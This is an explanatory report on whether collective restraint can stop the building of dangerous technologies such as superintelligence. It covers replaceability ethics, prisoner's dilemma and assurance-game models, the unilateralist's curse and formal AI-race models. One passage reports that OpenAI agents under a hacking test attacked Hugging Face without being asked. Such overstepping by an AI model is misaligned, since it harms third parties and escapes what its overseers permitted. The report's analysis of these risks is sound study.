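# Stopping others from building a dangerous technology: whether it can work, and why collective restraint is hard

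## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Nuclear weapons can kill people on a planetary scale. Engineered pathogens and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, may soon be able to kill or disempower people on that scale too. In this report, a dangerous capability is the ability to make or do something that could cause such harm, and a builder is a person, company or state that develops one. Since 1945 governments, scientists and campaigners have tried many ways of stopping builders, or at least of keeping their number small. The main obstacle is rivalry. A builder who would be glad if nobody had the capability may still develop it for fear that only somebody else will have it.

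Suppose a government laboratory offers a physicist a job on a project to build a weapon that could end civilisation. Both the physicist and the recruiter wish that nobody would ever have such a weapon. But the recruiter says that a rival country is also working on one and will eventually succeed, and that another physicist will take the job if this one turns it down.

Researchers at AI companies now face something close to this offer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of making a large AI model), resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw them. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* gives a fuller account of what they said. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the danger well but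 feel compelled to race because someone less careful will otherwise get there first. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

The recruiter's case rests partly on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if the physicist declined, and partly on the belief that the weapon will be built whatever anyone does. For AI, *What if we just didn't build AGI* traces this belief in inevitability to competition and money, since firms that don't adopt a cheaper and better method go out of business. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that such forces are as strong as people suppose. Alexander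 Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. So valuable inventions can go undeveloped for a decade. The example is weaker evidence about a race, since no rival was trying to develop penicillin first.

### Four answers to the offer

The physicist can build first, join in order to steer, refuse, or try to stop everyone.

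The argument for building first is that if somebody is going to have the weapon, it should be the side that is more careful or has better values, which can then deter the others. The strength of this argument depends on the technology. A country that wins a race to the atomic bomb can control the bomb, but a company that wins a race to superintelligence may gain nothing if it doesn't know how to control what it built. As Grace points out, a safety-minded team gains little by arriving first if it has no way to make the technology safe.

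Joining in order to steer means taking the post and arguing for safeguards from inside, or founding a careful company to set an example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends this course in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the danger depends on how builders go about their work, so one careful builder can raise the others' standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that after a few such messages the other companies take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that the example works best when it comes from the leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that rivals copy the racing as well as the safety practices, which is a bad trade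 if the practices are still far from adequate. Both effects are probably real, but the story about recruits is evidence only that safety practices spread, not of how much the field speeds up.

A physicist who refuses to work on the project at least stays out of it. Refusing also slows the project a little if good physicists are scarce, but may make no difference if there are plenty of them.

The remaining answer, and the one this report examines, is to try to stop everyone from building the weapon, including the physicist's own country. Restraint means not building something one could build. This answer needs collective restraint, in which everyone able to build the thing refrains, and no builder can bring that about just by deciding to refrain. Coxon combined this answer with refusal. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, and thought that preventing a global race might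 take a temporary ban on improving AI models.

Amodei wants a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible. A person could accept that a pause is infeasible without accepting that it is undesirable, or the reverse. On feasibility, Grace sees a double standard in people who dismiss worldwide coordination as absurdly ambitious but have spent many years trying to design a safe machine capable of taking over the world, when it is far from obvious that designing one is easier. That is a good reason to examine prevention carefully before dismissing it, but it is not evidence that prevention works.

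### The means of prevention

Grace suspects that people who hear "slow down AI" picture either terrorism or a utopian world agreement. Most of the available methods fall between these extremes and differ mainly in how much force they apply to a builder who disagrees.

Persuasion involves no coercion. Campaigners try to convince researchers, funders and voters that the technology is not worth having. This could in principle be enough where the technology also endangers whoever builds it. Grace observes that the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because almost everyone can see that it is a bad idea. Withholding knowledge is more coercive, since it hinders people who remain unconvinced. Scientists can keep results out of print, and companies can publish less about their methods. Scientists need credit for their discoveries, which makes withholding results difficult, but Grace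 describes a way around this in which a journal checks a result, records who found it first, and holds back the details until later.

Professional norms have some force because colleagues can shame or exclude a person who breaks them. They may take the form of a moratorium, an agreed and usually temporary halt to some line of work. Norms seem to hold better among scientists than among firms. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues this using the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Domestic law can also punish violators through courts and prisons. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human babies, and Grace notes that, without an explicit agreement, nearly all countries have held back from cloning or genetically altering people, even though doing so might make them more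 competitive. Similar laws can evidently arise in many countries at once. But each applies only within its own country, and a country that declines to pass one can become the place where the work continues.

Treaties are the usual remedy for that, but they bind only the states that join. Against a state that stays outside, or joins and cheats, other governments can use export controls, which deny it the materials or machines it needs, and sanctions, which damage its economy until it changes course. They can also sabotage the equipment or bomb the site, as Israel did to an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Sabotage and bombing don't require the builder's consent, but they risk starting the kind of war that prevention was supposed to make less likely.

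The same policy can serve different answers. A government that denies advanced chips to a rival while its own companies build as fast as they can is pursuing the first answer, building first. Export controls are part of collective restraint only if the government imposing them is also holding back.

### Why rivals build what neither wants

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the physicist's world. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, where they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells.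 If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

An arms race has the same structure, with "build" in place of "confess". Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. The argument assumes only that each side knows its own interests, so it holds even without distrust. A sincere promise of restraint from one side would not help, because the other would still do better by building and would now know it could do so unopposed. To escape the race, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing those who build or by making future dealings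 depend on present restraint.

The second picture is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt. Two hunters have agreed to catch a deer, which takes both of them, but either could slip away and catch a hare alone. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, each prefers half a deer to a whole hare, but a hunter who waits for the deer while the other chases a hare goes home with nothing. Similarly, each side deciding whether to build a dangerous technology prefers to refrain if the other refrains, and builds only if it expects the other to build. Each side needs confidence that the other will refrain, and a believable promise could provide it.

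A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game can look identical from outside, since both can end with everyone building. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of the AI race that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. That would be true in either game. Homeland Security News Wire reports that President Trump has rejected calls for an AI slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. If that fear is the whole reason, the game is one of assurance, and Grace points out that China is then, oddly, in an excellent position to propose restraint. The proposal would fail if the American government would want to be ahead even if China stopped building. Grace also argues that the prisoner's dilemma fits less well the more likely a technology is to destroy whoever builds it, because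 winning stops being worth anything.

Promises alone rarely convince rivals that an agreement will be kept. Verification is checking that the parties keep it, by inspection, satellites, spying or technical monitoring. It has to give warning early enough for the other parties to respond. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a sceptic of AI agreements who thinks that "breakout", a sudden dash by one party to finish the banned technology, would be too easy and too tempting for any agreement to survive.

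Checking is hardest when a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and dangerous purposes, because permitted and forbidden work look alike. The machines that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. A laboratory may alter a virus to make a vaccine or to make the virus more dangerous. Even an inspector with full access may have to guess what the work is for.

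Nonproliferation aims to keep more states or groups from acquiring a weapon. It usually begins after somebody already has one. It requires less than collective restraint does, and from fewer parties, because the existing owners may keep theirs. This is one reason those left without the weapon tend to resent it.

### What would count as success

Whether prevention is realistic depends on its goal, which might be to stop the technology from being built at all, to delay it, or to limit how many actors have it. An effort can fail at one of these goals and succeed at another, and much of the disagreement about past cases comes from people judging them by different goals.

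Stopping is the hardest outcome to establish, because evidence can show at most that a technology has stayed unbuilt for a long time although somebody could have built it. Even then, a ban may not be the reason, since a technology nobody wants would stay unbuilt without one. Grace lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the technologies that the world has held back, but adds in brackets that perhaps these weapons just aren't very useful.

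Delay is more common than a permanent stop, and people tend to undervalue it. Grace describes a habit of treating any pause that cannot last forever as if it lasted no time. But delays can last decades, as when American regulators kept vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. That case also shows that delaying a good technology can do harm. The value of delaying a dangerous capability depends on what people do with the extra time. If they do nothing, the danger just arrives later. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense to him in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong AI models from the weak ones they had, but that he now thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

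Limiting how many actors have a technology helps more against some dangers than others. Each additional nuclear state adds another government that might start a war, lose a warhead or misread a radar screen, so a world with nine nuclear states is plausibly a good deal safer than one with thirty. With a pathogen that spreads by itself, or an AI system that escapes control, one careless builder may be enough to cause a disaster. Cutting the number of builders from ten to two would still help, since two would make fewer mistakes and could reach an agreement more easily, but most of the danger would remain if either was likely to fail.

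### Why the question is pressing, and what evidence bears on it

In late 2026 this question is pressing and still unanswered. Amodei gives two reasons for alarm. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is that in July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had asked them to attack. That same month 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They use "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported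 that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed some version of pacing by September. At the end of November Anthropic put off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Most of the people in the industry who are asking for collective restraint are still building AI.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether collective restraint can work. Philosophical argument can test whether "others will build it anyway" would justify taking part if it were true, but cannot establish that it is true. Formal models show how dangerous or how profitable a technology must be before restraint holds, but the real numbers have to come from elsewhere. In laboratory experiments people face the choice themselves, for stakes of a few dollars. Surveys can show whether people believe in the danger at all,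 which matters greatly if the game is one of assurance. Histories of scientists and treaties record what happened under real pressure, but the cases are few and their relevance is disputed. The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes, denies that nuclear weapons are in any way analogous to advanced AI. Statistics on nuclear proliferation allow comparison across many countries, but the states that sign a treaty may be the ones that never wanted the bomb. The AI companies' own attempt to slow down is the most direct evidence about AI, but it is only a few months old.

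## Arguments about what one person should do

The recruiter tells the physicist that someone else will take the job, and invites the conclusion that accepting it does no harm. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. If the physicist refuses, somebody else will take the job.
2. The replacement will do the work just as well, so the weapon will arrive just as soon.
3. The choice has no other effects worth counting.
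4. An act is wrong only if it makes things turn out worse than they otherwise would have.

### Is there really a replacement?

The same reasoning appears in advice about ordinary careers. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turns the job down, the charity hires someone slightly less efficient who saves nine, so by taking it she saves only one extra life a week. Similarly, a weapons physicist who is slightly better than the next candidate adds only the harm that the other candidate would not have caused.

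80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, promoted this argument in its early years and later apologised for presenting it too simply. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) lists several ways a replacement may fail to cancel out a refusal. The employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary. The person who got the offer is presumably the best candidate, and the next best may be a good deal worse. The replacement also leaves another job, which a third person fills, and so on. Benjamin Todd calls this the Iteration Effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), and says it is therefore a mistake to compare oneself with a single replacement. If the weapons laboratory hires someone away from cancer research, the refusal has reduced cancer research, though the physicist is now free to do that work.

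80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) applies the point to the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies pay high salaries and hire fast, which suggests that they are short of talented people. If so, one more able recruit adds to the work that gets done. This evidence is indirect, and it is probably stronger for experienced researchers than for posts with hundreds of good applicants.

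### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose the weapons project will do 1,000 units of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability), and leaving the physicist's post empty would reduce this by 10 units. If the physicist refuses the post, the laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of finding a replacement, who would contribute 95 per cent as much. The expected harm done through the post is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 units. The refusal therefore prevents 1.45 units, which is about a seventh of the harm the physicist would have contributed and about 0.15 per cent of the project's total.

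Suppose the physicist also campaigns against the project, and this adds one percentage point to the chance that the government cancels it. The campaign then prevents an expected 10 units (one per cent of 1,000), about seven times what the refusal prevents.

| What the physicist does | Invented assumption | Units of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Replacement certain | 0.5 |
| Refuses | Replacement 90% likely | 1.45 |
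| Refuses | Replacement 50% likely | 5.25 |
| Campaigns | 1 in 100 chance of stopping the project | 10 |
| Campaigns | 1 in 1,000 chance | 1 |
| Campaigns | 1 in 10,000 chance | 0.1 |

Whether campaigning prevents more than refusing depends mostly on the chance of stopping the project. Campaigning prevents more if that chance is above about 1 in 690, and sensible people might put it anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Uncertainty about the replacement matters less, because refusing is worth between 0.5 and 10 units whatever one assumes about them.

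The example also assumes that cancelling the project removes the harm. If a rival country would then finish the weapon and cause 90 per cent of the harm, the campaigner's 10 units shrink to 1, and slowing the project by refusing would probably be worth less too. Stopping only one's own side may achieve little, because countries can be replaceable just as physicists can.

### Does it matter who does the harm?

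Suppose the recruiter is right and a willing replacement is waiting. Bernard Williams (1973) describes such a case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a man without scruples who will push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this man alarms him.

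Under utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, George should accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, and traces it to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that doctrine, George's opposition to these weapons is just one more preference to weigh, and he can be obliged to spend his career working on them because another man would pursue the work zealously. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it separates his actions from the convictions around which he has built his life.

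In Williams's other case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers a traveller named Jim the chance to save the rest by shooting one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he finds the answer less obvious than utilitarians do. So his argument does not show that a physicist must refuse to take part, whatever the consequences. It is weakest where taking part would save many lives, and people who join dangerous projects often believe that their work will do so.

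Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, starts with the example of a similar scientist but ends up closer to the recruiter's view. He thinks the argument that someone else will do the work anyway is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He also sees that it seems to excuse far too much, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a gas chamber guard.

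Glover first deals with people whose share of a harm is too small to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's plate. The bandits later have moral qualms, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, but no villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed no one. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same principle, an engineer can't avoid responsibility for a dangerous AI system just because a thousand other people also worked on it. But the principle doesn't settle whether the engineer is responsible if a replacement would have done the same work anyway.

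Glover also rejects the familiar reply, "What if everyone did that?" The act, fully described, is "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take", and if everyone did that, the result would be no worse. Ignoring what other people will do can lead to disaster. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because all would be well if everyone disarmed, and then be destroyed because nobody else had.

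Fairness might give the physicist another reason to refuse, if others are giving up good jobs to hold the project back. Glover thinks shirking is unfair when it makes other people work harder, as when one of several people pushing a car stops pushing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on the paper, replies that someone who cares about fairness thinks unfairness is bad even when it burdens nobody. That reply seems right, but it gives the physicist a reason to refuse only once some people are already refusing.

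According to Glover, the recruiter's argument usually fails because the choice has other effects. A scientist who refuses can look for useful work that the other applicants may not care about doing. A refusal on principle may slightly change what colleagues think of the research, and the refuser can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some effects also spiral, as when a party's poor election result persuades voters to desert it and its next result is worse. Refusals might spread in the same way, though Glover warns that it is often impossible to tell where a spiral will begin. Williams had thought the effects on public opinion negligible in George's case because George was not a public figure. Both are probably right about different people, since Coxon's resignation reached an enormous audience but most resignations reach a few colleagues.

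Glover accepts the argument when the side effects are too small to matter. He thinks that refusing only to avoid taking part in a wrong gives too much importance to one's own character, and that other people are likely to suffer for it. Williams disagrees, and many moral theories support his view. 80,000 Hours notes that most theories that don't judge acts by consequences alone forbid shooting someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

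### From refusing to preventing

Refusing to work on a dangerous project leaves most of the danger in place. The doctrine of negative responsibility, which implied that George should take the job, also gives the physicist a reason to try to stop the project. People who reject the full doctrine can still accept this reason, because most moral views require people to prevent a great harm when they can do so with modest sacrifice. How much this duty requires depends on the person. An AI researcher whom legislators would listen to has a stronger duty to speak than a junior technician with a family to support.

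Grace argues that people worried about AI should seriously consider trying to slow it down. She counts three things as slowing down: reducing the overall speed of progress, moving people and money from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there is good reason to think them safe. Her first guess about whether to try is a strong "probably", though she doesn't commit to any particular measure. Some of her opponents worry that campaigning for slower progress would betray friends at AI companies who take safety seriously. She replies that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world, and that many of these researchers are also worried about AI's dangers. In the survey she cites, the median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent.

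Others object that if "we" slow down, "they" will win. Grace asks who "we" are, since a person in America can also talk to people in China. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred wrote back. That is some evidence that foreign researchers can be reached, but it isn't evidence that their governments would listen to them.

Even if disaster isn't certain, a substantial risk of killing everyone is worth avoiding as long as there is a tolerable way to avoid it. The growth of AI depends on a few chip factories, vast investment and government support, so there are places where people could intervene. But they may still fail, as people with good causes often do.

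Slowing down could also backfire. According to 80,000 Hours, if the supply of computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, progress may be faster afterwards, leaving less time to study models that are nearly dangerous. Grace also acknowledges that people who expect AI to bring much longer lives may fear that a delay would mean dying just before it does. Objections like these matter for deciding what to slow and when, but they would be much weaker if the technology were a weapon with no peaceful use.

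Refusal has more effect when more people refuse. An essay on the website of Science for Peace, a Canadian organisation, proposes that scientists and engineers gradually develop a shared code of ethics, as doctors have, so that responsibility is collective. The writer admits that this much mutual commitment is not currently achievable.

### The case for joining or building first

A physicist who refuses to work on the weapon gives up any influence over how carefully others build it. In the invented example, an insider who made the whole project just 1 per cent less harmful would prevent 10 units of harm. Joining would add only 1.45 units, because a replacement would probably have done most of the same work. So the more replaceable the physicist is, the less harm they add by joining in the hope of influencing the project.

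Amodei's story about recruits is one piece of evidence that careful builders influence others, and Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" is another. Anthropic adopted this set of rules for introducing more powerful models safely in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, this seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within about a year. Insiders can also study the strongest models, protect them from theft, and complain or resign publicly if their company does something reckless.

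Most jobs at these companies offer little chance to influence what the company does. 80,000 Hours judges that the great majority mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. It generally advises against taking those jobs, but rates some safety and security jobs among the most useful anywhere. It also warns that recruits may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, and may find the pay hard to give up. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. A recruit who expects to make the company act more responsibly may therefore have less influence after a few years than at the start.

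Those who defend joining a harmful organisation can point to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to working for such an organisation has to explain why people rightly admire Schindler. But Schindler deliberately ran the factories inefficiently, and few people who join a weapons laboratory or an AI company plan to work that way. Glover considers a scientist who does, working just hard enough to avoid dismissal, and doubts that a person can keep up the deception for years without becoming dishonest in other parts of life.

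Another problem with the argument for building first is that every builder can use it. Each company or country can believe that it is more careful than its rivals or has better values. They can't all be right, but the argument gives them all the same justification for building. The argument also helps to make its own premise true. One company builds because it expects a second to build, the second sees this and builds too, and each can then cite the other as proof that the technology was coming anyway.

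A builder who says "others will build it anyway" may be right, even if those others would build only out of fear. But whether they build depends partly on what people expect, and persuasion can change expectations. Changing them might be enough to stop the race in an assurance game, though not in a prisoner's dilemma.

A defender of building first may say that the winner's values matter too much to risk letting someone else win. Grace suspects that any group of humans who could control a superintelligence would have a similar chance of creating a good future. The opponent in her imagined dialogue answers that a more foolish winner might lock in its current values before thinking them through. She doesn't settle the point, and it seems hard to settle without knowing who would win.

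### Limits on what a private person may do

Grace's suggestions for slowing AI include lobbying companies to agree on when to pause a model's release, moving investments, and organising researchers who think their own work could kill everyone. Like refusing to work, testifying about what one has seen and pressing for new laws, these actions leave the decision about the project with other people, who can hear the opposing case, say no, or reverse the policy later if the campaigner turns out to be wrong. Testimony is harder to justify when it breaks a promise of confidentiality, but a person who reports a grave danger to a regulator still leaves the regulator to judge it.

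Killing or injuring people to stop a project violates the victims' rights and takes the decision away from everyone else. 80,000 Hours' career article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* uses a terrorist bombing to illustrate the widely held principle that it is wrong to kill innocent people as a means to a goal, even if the killer expects the act to do more good than harm in the long run.

Someone who fears for the whole planet may argue that the stakes outweigh anybody's rights, and most ethicists allow exceptions in emergencies. 80,000 Hours has the rough impression from the literature that many people think a serious harm becomes permissible when the benefit is about a hundred times larger. But that ratio assumes the benefit is certain, and the benefit of violence is very doubtful. Laboratories can replace staff and rebuild equipment, so replaceability weakens the case for an attack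 just as it weakens the case for a refusal. Governments would probably respond with guards and secrecy, and secrecy would make any later agreement harder to verify. Lawful campaigners would lose the trust of the public and of the researchers they hoped to persuade, while rivals that had not been attacked would gain ground.

The attacker may also be wrong about the danger. 80,000 Hours notes that people who did harm for the sake of a greater good have a terrible record. When many people could each act alone, one person with bad judgement is enough to impose the consequences on everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. And if believing that the world is at stake justified violence, it would also justify violence by people who believe that slowing AI will cause millions of deaths.

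Illegal sabotage that injures nobody avoids the worst of these wrongs, but it would provoke much the same response and could cause an accident in a place where accidents are especially dangerous. Governments sometimes sabotage or bomb foreign weapons programmes, and they too can be wrong. But unlike a private saboteur, they have intelligence services to check their beliefs and diplomats to negotiate afterwards, and some of them answer to courts and voters.

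The answer in the invented example depended on the chance that an attempt at prevention succeeds, and no one can work out that chance by moral argument. If it is close to zero, a physicist who cares about consequences might do better to join the project and try to steer it, or to work on something else. If it is even 1 in 100, trying to stop the project could matter far more than refusing to work on it. The chance depends on how rivals react to each other's restraint and whether they can check on it. Past attempts offer some evidence, including those of Leo Szilard, who urged fellow physicists to keep their nuclear research secret, and Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project.

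## Models of racing and restraint

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each build a dangerous technology, with the following invented payoffs. If neither builds it, both get 0. If only one builds it, the builder gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected gain of 0. If one or both build it and a catastrophe follows, both lose 100 instead. Let p be the chance of catastrophe with one builder and P the chance with two. P is larger because two builders can have more accidents and a race leaves less time for precautions.

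If p is 5 per cent and P is 12 per cent, a lone builder's expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the expected payoff of the rival who refrained is −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5. If both build, each has an expected payoff of −0.12 × 100 = −12. The table gives A's expected payoffs in this case and in two more dangerous ones. B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | p = 5%, P = 12% | p = 10%, P = 18% | p = 20%, P = 30% |
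|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 4.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Only B builds | −14.5 | −19 | −28 |
| Both build | −12 | −18 | −30 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Refraining is always best |

At 5 per cent, A does better by building whether B refrains (4.5 against 0) or builds (−12 against −14.5). The same is true for B, so both build and each expects −12, although each would get 0 if both refrained. At 10 per cent, building alone is worse than both refraining, so A will refrain if it is sure that B will. But if B builds, A loses slightly less by building too. At 20 per cent, a second builder adds so much danger that A would rather let B win than build as well. Neither side then needs a promise from the other, as long as both understand the danger.

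Building alone is worthwhile only if 10 × (1 − p) is more than 100 × p, which means p must be below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect that comparison, so the fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out.

The penalty for losing the race affects how much each side must trust the other before it refrains. In the assurance game, if A thinks B is as likely to build as not, refraining gives A an expected −9.5 (half of −19), and building gives the same (half of −1 plus half of −18). A should therefore refrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to refrain. But if the penalty for losing were 50 instead of 10, A would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that B would refrain, and few governments are that sure of a rival they cannot inspect.

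Now suppose A and B disagree about the danger: A believes p is 5 per cent and B believes it is 10 per cent, with P as in the table. A builds whatever B does. B sees this and builds too, although B thinks both would be better off refraining. If B instead believed p was 20 per cent, B would refrain, but A would still build. If A believes p is 10 per cent and B believes it is 20 per cent, A can count on B to refrain, so A refrains too. In each case, the more optimistic player determines whether anyone builds. Campaigners may therefore achieve little by making a worried government more worried, unless they also reach the least worried government that is able to build.

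### When many can build

Suppose that ten countries or companies can build the technology, and that each refrains with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 40 per cent that at least one builds it. With two possible builders, that chance would be about 10 per cent. To get it that low with ten, each would have to refrain with a probability of about 99 per cent. If the 95 per cent covers a single year, the chance that all ten refrain for five years is about 8 per cent.

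Real builders don't decide independently. If the same evidence sways all of them, they will tend to build or refrain together, and the chance that at least one builds will be lower than 40 per cent. But they also watch each other, and the fear that another will build may make each less likely to refrain.

The number of actors matters even when nobody is selfish, because of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each carry out a plan alone. Each estimates the plan's value and is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. If each acts on their own estimate, the plan goes ahead whenever the most optimistic person thinks it is a good idea. Suppose the plan is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have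 a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good plan. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about half, and with ten it is over 80 per cent. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, for example. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

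Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, although sometimes sharing it is the dangerous act. If scientists working on a vaccine accidentally make a form of HIV that spreads through the air, they can't consult widely about whether to publish without spreading the dangerous information. Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic of the group, as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the likelihood that the winning bid is too high. Under one set of assumptions, if two people are able to act, each should do so only if they estimate the plan's value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

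People can also keep their own opinion but let a law, a vote or an appointed person decide what they do. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting, though nobody would accept it. A vote will favour building a technology if only those able to build it can take part, because some of the people who thought it dangerous will never have acquired the ability.

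A rule against acting alone would also have stopped some people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that the vote could include outsiders. But including outsiders makes the rule easier to evade, since a person who gets to choose the voters can often find a majority.

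The curse works in the other direction when any one member of a group can stop something, because the most pessimistic member then decides. For example, one permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others support. So the argument also applies to people who would act alone to stop others from building. Anyone considering sabotaging a laboratory, or any government considering bombing one, should ask why others with the same information and power have held back. The danger may be smaller than it looks, or an attack may do less good than expected. The others' restraint is weaker evidence of this if they are just afraid of being caught. The argument hardly applies to campaigning, which succeeds only if other people are persuaded.

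### Formal models of AI races

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at the maximum enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

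In a model where two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. A team that cuts safety makes a disaster more likely only if it wins, and it wins less often when there are more teams, so it has less reason to be careful. With two teams, halving the enmity removes the danger, because each team then minds losing much less.

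The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

Every team in this model has to build, so the model can explain why builders become careless but not when they would stop. A team also loses no more from a disaster than it would gain by succeeding, whereas in the example of A and B the loss is ten times the value of winning. Restraint is more valuable when the possible loss is that large.

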